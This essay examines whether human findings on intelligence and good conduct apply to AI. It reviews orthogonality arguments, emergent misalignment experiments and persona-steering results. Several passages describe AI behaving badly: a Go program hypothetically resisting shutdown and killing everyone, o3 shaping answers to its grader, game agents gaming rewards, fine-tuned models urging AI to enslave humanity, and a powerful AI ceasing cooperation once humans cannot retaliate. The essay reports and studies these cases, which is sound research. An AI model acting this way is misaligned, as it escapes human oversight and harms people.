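Some AI developers already say they want models to use judgment. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. It reasons that rules cannot anticipate every situation, and that training a model to follow a rule where the rule makes no sense could teach the model the wrong lesson about what kind of system it is.

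The company also accepts that rules are more predictable and harder for a user to argue a model out of. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never giving serious help to people trying to make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

This division resembles the one Johnson and colleagues propose between simple strategies and the judgment needed to choose among them. Fixed rules make sense where a single mistake could be catastrophic and exceptions are very rare. But the document states what Anthropic wants, and only tests of its models' behavior can show how well they match that.

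### Wiser individuals and wiser institutions

All these efforts try to improve one mind at a time. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?* (2026), Grossmann describes asking leading behavioral scientists on a podcast how communities could change their structure to make wiser decisions. Most answered with advice for individuals, such as handling emotions better or considering other perspectives.

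Grossmann objects that what is good for each person may be bad for the group. As a new professor, Grossmann concentrated on each student's performance. The students began to compete and found it hard to admit mistakes, although the lab studied intellectual humility. Repairing this took years of giving credit for help and criticism, and of holding informal meetings where people could safely discuss unfinished ideas.

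Grossmann also argues that changing individuals may have less effect than it seems to. In more than 100 government trials covering 23 million people, nudges (small changes in how officials present a choice) shifted behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in studies published in academic journals. Nudges can also reduce support for stronger measures. In one experiment, people who learned about a nudge toward green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax.

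Similar problems could arise with AI. A trading system that sells whenever it is uncertain may be prudent, but thousands of such systems selling at once could cause a crash. A medical model that flags uncertain results helps patients only if the hospital gives doctors time to investigate. Johnson and colleagues allow for such problems in their proposal, which treats AI systems as new members of society whose conduct will depend partly on governments, markets and other institutions.

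Institutions also matter because developers have to repeat wisdom training for every new model, and a company under pressure to release a model may cut its training short. A requirement for independent testing before release would apply to every model, including those whose developers never tried to make them wise.

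## Which causes of the human findings are present in AI

A correlation found in people is evidence about AI only if whatever causes it in people also operates in AI. Taxi drivers with twenty years of experience usually know more side streets than beginners because they have made more trips. Spending twenty years in a car doesn't add streets to a navigation device's map. The map may still include the side streets, but the finding about drivers is no evidence that it does.

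Language models clearly lack some likely causes of the human findings, such as a secure childhood, and clearly have others, such as knowledge of social norms. A few philosophers think that one cause, reason, would operate in any sufficiently intelligent agent. If they are right, the other causes matter much less.

### Moral truth as a motive

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to a combination of three claims: that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover these truths, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it (moral internalism). If all three hold, a superintelligent AI would know what is right and want to do it. Häggström accepts that even an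 AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in the debate, would then probably give up paperclips for something better.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialize in the foundations of ethics. About 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an online essay, puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%, but that figure is for realism alone.

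Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Strict internalists accept that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to act on them. They say only that when this person writes that lying is wrong, they don't fully mean it and so aren't really making a moral judgment. Similarly, if an AI said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that the AI had not made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung notes is not comforting.

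Bostrom replies differently, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be superb at predicting events and making plans. Bostrom argues that an AI could likewise be extremely good at getting things done while lacking whatever else a full grasp of moral truth requires.

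People might not benefit even if the argument worked. Häggström points out that if the true morality required maximizing pleasure, an AI that acted on it might replace humans with an arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

### Reason and impartiality

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that reasoning widens people's concern for others, and that this doesn't require moral truths that exist independently of living beings. People who have to defend their conduct to a group need reasons that give their own interests no special weight, since "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on to go a short way may find it hard to get off. Once they accept that their own interests don't matter more just because they are theirs, they find it harder to explain why the interests of their own city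 or nation should matter more.

Progress of this kind has been slow and uneven. Plato argued that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks, but he allowed them to enslave non-Greeks. In 1790 France stopped confiscating the property of foreigners who died there. It soon limited this protection to citizens of countries that gave the French the same protection, and dropped that condition only in 1819.

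Singer expects rational, social beings anywhere to tend toward impartiality, though perhaps more weakly than people have. Being social matters because the process starts with needing others to accept what one does. Current language models are in a similar position, since developers reward answers that people accept. An AI system that no longer needed anyone's acceptance would have no reason to start moving toward impartiality.

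An agent could also agree that its own interests count no more than anyone else's and still not care about anyone's. The studies of ethics professors suggest that even people do not always act on arguments they accept.

### An argument from learning one's goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to persuade Bostrom with premises Bostrom mostly accepts. No programmer could write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples or clips too small to hold paper, so the AI would have to work out what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together.

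To plan coherently, the AI would have to consider the goals of its future selves. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so the AI would find no sharp distinction between a future self and a descendant. Petersen extends the argument backward to the people who built the AI, and from them to everyone else. An AI that fitted all these goals together would be doing something close to ethics.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. Even if each step in the argument is 82% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them hold is only about 30% if there are six steps (0.82⁶). Petersen also concedes that the argument fails for an AI with a goal simple enough to specify exactly.

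The step back to what the builders wanted seems the weakest. Human desires evolved because they led to descendants, yet people who understand this use contraception and see nothing incoherent in it. An AI could likewise understand what its builders wanted without wanting it too.

Language models fit Petersen's starting point, because nobody writes out their values line by line. But they learn their tendencies from text and rewards, and a badly chosen reward can produce harmful ones.

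### Desires that reason cannot supply

The opposing view is much older. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reasoning shows people how to get what they want but cannot by itself make them want anything. A merchant, for example, adds up an account to pay a debt, and would otherwise have no interest in the total. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work.

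Hume also explained why people believe the opposite. Some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are instincts that can be so calm that people mistake them for reason. If so, someone who thinks a problem through and decides to be kind may be acting on an instinct they already had. An AI system without that instinct could reason just as well and never decide to be kind.

Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

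Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by arguing that anyone who denies it must believe there is some goal that no highly capable system could have. They must also believe that a society that badly wanted to build a highly capable system with that goal would fail, even with huge resources and a million years, and that no pattern of rewards could train one. These claims are very strong and seem hard to defend. Myers and Everett quote Armstrong's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

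Current training methods also seem to keep goals and ability separate. Dung notes that reinforcement learning can train a system to pursue more or less any reward, even a pointless one. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could train an AI to handle complex real-world tasks of every kind.

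None of these arguments shows that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for arguing that intelligent AI could have bad goals and then proceeding as if it probably would. The objection is fair, and Armstrong concludes from the thesis only that developers cannot rely on intelligence to give an AI good goals and have to work on its goals directly.

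Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. People sometimes cite history like this as evidence that good goals are likely, but the pattern could exist even if intelligence had no effect on anyone's morals. Many of Germany's leading scientists were Jewish, and most of those in other countries had the same reasons to oppose the Nazis as their neighbors did.

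### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise, that superintelligent AI is realistic and would be out of human control, the word means the full range of human abilities at a higher level. In the second, the orthogonality thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it means skill at reaching whatever goal one has, which they call instrumental intelligence. They see no reason to think the second premise is true of an agent with all human abilities, because such an agent could ask whether its goals were any good, as people sometimes do.

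Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that plays Go. In the usual story, the program realizes that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it could not also realize that promises matter or that some things are more important than Go. They argue that if it can think beyond the board at all, any limit on what else it can think about is arbitrary.

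Häggström answers that the program could consider such thoughts and reject them. More intelligent agents are also better at rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A program whose only goal is to win at Go would take "better" to mean "more wins", so it would place no value on a promise that didn't help it win. It would judge any change of goal by the same standard, and it would win fewer games if it stopped trying to win. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that offers a paperclip maker a mountain of paperclips in return for adopting a new goal.

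Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligent AI to be the best in the world at saying what one ought to do. The thesis implies only that the AI might not care about doing it. In Myers and Everett's terms, Müller and Cannon give a reason to expect moral competence but none to expect moral motivation.

These replies work well for an agent with a single, clear goal. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't know exactly what they want. Language models may be more like people here, since training gives them many overlapping tendencies. Reflection could therefore change a model's goals, but the argument doesn't show that it would improve them. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

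### Knowledge of norms and of harm

Of the possible causes other than reason, knowledge is the one AI most clearly has. Intelligent people probably learn faster what others approve of and foresee more of the harm an act could do. A language model learns these things from its training text, which includes far more laws, quarrels and apologies than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice morally important features of a situation and learning to notice other important features depend on each other. If so, moral sensitivity would tend to come with high ability, and removing it would damage other skills. This is plausible for moral competence, although some models missed one-word changes that turned a cruel act into a harmless one. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, but psychopathy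 is almost unrelated to general intelligence.

People act on their knowledge of norms because they want approval or don't want to hurt anyone. In a language model, the closest thing to approval is a high score from the grader during post-training. A model can use its knowledge of norms to earn that score. As o3's training went on, its behavior depended more on what it expected the grader to reward. If the grader cannot tell an honest answer from one that only sounds honest, knowing norms better may just make the model sound more honest.

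### Dealings with others who can retaliate

Intelligent students learned to cooperate because partners they cheated later stopped cooperating with them. The same calculation could influence any AI system that plans ahead, but its effect depends on how much the partner can harm the system in return.

In the Warwick prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 points a round when both cooperated, 50 for cheating a cooperator, and 25 when both defected. Suppose instead that one player is much more powerful, so that after it cheats, its partner can only hold it down to *P* points a round. If δ is the chance of another round, the powerful player does at least as well by cooperating when

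48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/(50 − *P*).

| Points per round after the partner retaliates (*P*) | 25 | 40 | 45 | 48 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round needed for cooperation to pay | 8% | 20% | 40% | Impossible |

A powerful player that does as well without its partner's cooperation as with it gains nothing by cooperating, however many times the two interact. Very intelligent people are rarely in that position, because they still need other people for food, work and company. An AI system far more capable than the people around it might be, and the foresight that had led it to cooperate would then lead it to stop. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

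Many conversations with today's models start without any memory of earlier ones, and a user who catches a model lying can do little except stop using it. The developer has much more power because it can retrain or withdraw the model.

People also have inner reasons to be reliable. Johnson and colleagues describe punishment and loss of reputation as external consequences of cheating, and shame and guilt as internal ones. People from the same culture can assume that others feel shame and guilt, but an AI may not share these emotions. Bostrom mentions a possible substitute. If others could inspect an agent's goals, the agent might do best to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. That would require a reliable way to check an AI system's goals, and current methods are imperfect.

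### Upbringing, schooling and security

Some of the link between intelligence and good conduct in people comes from family background rather than intelligence itself. Surroundings may also influence what people use their intelligence for. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) reports that in Britain, ability and trust are less closely linked among people who had a disadvantaged childhood, even after adjusting for their current circumstances.

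A language model's developer does some of what parents and teachers do for a child, by choosing its training data and rewarding some answers over others. A rich and careful company may produce models that are both capable and well-behaved, much as a good home may produce a clever and honest child.

This link between capability and good conduct could easily disappear. Myers and Everett warn that competition could lead companies to spend less on safety, and that some developers may release models without safety training. Further training can also undo a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact, whereas nobody can undo an adult's good upbringing.

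Even in people, it is hard to say which parts of an upbringing matter, and longer compulsory schooling did little to increase voting or giving. Developers therefore cannot simply copy what works in people.

### Evolved empathy

Humans depend on one another and usually feel some concern for others. Bostrom observes that any intelligent social species might have evolved loyalty to its group, resentment of free riders and concern for reputation, but that an artificial mind need not have any of these motives.

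The studies show how more intelligent people behave, but most of those people also have normal emotions. The studies therefore provide very little evidence about intelligence without those emotions, and larger samples cannot remove this limit. The closest human example is psychopathy, and a high IQ does not seem to give people empathy they would otherwise lack.

A language model can write a kind letter to a grieving widow because many people have written such letters. It may also have learned something that functions like empathy, in that it avoids hurting people even when nobody has asked it to be kind. Researchers would have to study the model's behavior and internal workings to find out.

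### Living with the results of one's choices

People may grow wiser by reflecting on the results of their own mistakes. Someone who gives a friend bad advice may see the damage for years. A language model that advises a stranger to quit a job usually receives no information about the outcome, and its training may have ended months earlier.

Models get feedback in reinforcement learning, but mostly on tasks that a grader can score soon afterwards. For a coding model, this feedback can show that a program failed a test, but it is much less likely to show that the program was impossible to maintain three years later. Training text also contains many people's accounts of their regrets, which are a form of second-hand experience.

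It is unclear how much models lose by lacking life experience, because experience alone does little to make people wiser. Much of the benefit seems to come from how people think about an event afterward, and an AI system with a lasting memory could perhaps think about past events in a similar way.

### Traits that go together in human text

The best argument that human findings carry over to AI rests on how models are trained to predict text, and it does not require a model to have a childhood or evolved emotions. A model predicts text better if it can work out what sort of person the writer or a character is. For example, a character who cheats customers in the first chapter of a novel is more likely to betray a friend in the fifth. If a model learns that such traits go together, training that strengthens one of them may strengthen the others.

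The main evidence comes from experiments first reported in 2025 and described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then sometimes included harmful or violent advice, or claims that AI should enslave humanity. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and found it in several other models too.

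*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the rate in the original work was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance. It also reports that most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when the original researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Since the code was identical, the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

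That paper then tested what causes the effect in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that existed before the harmful training and seemed to correspond to a kind of character. Blocking the pattern during that training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the pattern causes the effect, at least in this model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes similar work on a "toxic persona" that researchers could strengthen or weaken.

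Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterward. This also suggests that harmful training strengthens something the model had already learned.

Honesty can decline along with other traits. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and honesty on the MASK benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction of honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, above its original level, but left 24.2% and 20.8% of answers misaligned. Honesty and other good conduct are therefore connected in this model but not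 the same.

The traits also don't all change together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. It adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, partly because they have tested each explanation on different models and data. Among ordinary models, too, good conduct on one test is a poor predictor of conduct on another. Harmful training may strongly shift a model along a dimension on which most released models hardly differ.

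These experiments support the idea that some good traits go together in models, and that some bad ones do too. Developers might therefore be able to improve several good traits by training a model in only a few, as happened in the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues. But none of the experiments made a model better by making it more intelligent. According to the survey, emergent misalignment becomes stronger in larger models, so greater ability may help a model generalize from bad lessons as well as good ones.

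Human text is also an unreliable source for a link between intelligence and goodness. It contains both wise doctors and brilliant murderers, and the murderers may be more common in novels than in life. A model will learn about clever people from how writers describe them, which may differ from how clever people behave.

### Ten standard deviations above the average

Even if every cause were present in AI, the human data could not show how a superintelligent system would behave. Suppose that people's conduct, on some measure, improves by .15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence, which is a little less than many of the human correlations. If that relationship stayed linear, a system with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the human average, would score 1.5 standard deviations above average on conduct, better than about 93% of people.

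But only about 1 person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average in intelligence, so there are almost no data beyond that point. The table compares the straight line with two other possibilities. In one, conduct stops improving at three standard deviations. In the other, it follows the curve 0.159*x* − 0.003*x*³, where *x* is intelligence in standard deviations from the average.

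| Intelligence, in standard deviations above average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| No improvement after 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Curve | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | −1.41 |

If intelligence follows a bell curve, the best-fitting straight line for the third possibility also has a slope of .15. A study would need roughly 140,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the relationship bends. Yet at ten standard deviations above average intelligence, the third possibility predicts worse conduct than that of about 92% of people.

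Very large data sets could rule out this curve, but not one that bends at a higher level of intelligence. Sweden's military records cover more than a million men, but everyone more than about 1.75 standard deviations above average gets the same top score. In Finland, more intelligent men committed less crime, but the decline leveled off among the most intelligent, so a change near the top is a real possibility.

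Even if the straight line held, it would be only weakly reassuring. With a correlation of .15, people vary around the line almost as much as they vary overall, so a system ten standard deviations above the mean would still have about a 6% chance of behaving worse than the average person. The line is also based on data from people, who have childhoods, evolved emotions and a need for one another. An AI system without these might not fall near the line at any level of intelligence.

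### The main findings compared

The verdicts in this table are judgments about causes, several of which are uncertain even in people. "Carries over" is not always good news, because some of the human findings are that intelligence or knowledge makes little difference to conduct.

| Human finding | Likely cause | Is the cause present in AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated and verbally able people score higher on tests of moral reasoning | Knowledge of moral arguments, much of it from reading | Yes, from training text | Carries over, but only for moral competence |
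| More intelligent people score somewhat higher on the Berlin wisdom test | Knowledge about life | Yes, at second hand | Carries over, but only for what models say |
| More intelligent men give and vote more | Knowing what others approve of, and family background | Knowledge of norms, with post-training in place of a family | Partly |
| More intelligent men have fewer convictions | More to lose, perhaps less impulsiveness, and less risk of arrest | No career to lose, and no clear counterpart to the rest | Does not |
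| More intelligent groups cooperate more in repeated games | Foresight, and partners who can retaliate | Foresight, but retaliation works only while the AI needs others | Partly |
| Intelligence makes little consistent difference to one-time giving | Intelligence serves aims that people already have | Probably | Carries over |
| Intelligence is almost unrelated to psychopathy | Empathy comes mostly from other sources | Yes, since a model would also need another source of concern for people | Carries over |
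| People with better moral reasoning behave slightly better | Unclear, but possibly upbringing and a wish to act on one's judgments | Depends on post-training | Partly |
| Ethics professors behave much like their colleagues | Knowing moral arguments gives people little extra motive | Yes, since models can also know arguments without acting on them | Carries over |
| Older people share more money | Wealth, changed priorities late in life, or the customs they grew up with | No | Does not |
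| People who explore the meaning of hard events score as wiser | Reflection on their own lives | Mostly not, though models learn from other people's accounts | Does not |
| Imagining a trusted person's advice leads to wiser answers | People know more than they use when they answer at once | Possibly, but this needs testing | Partly |
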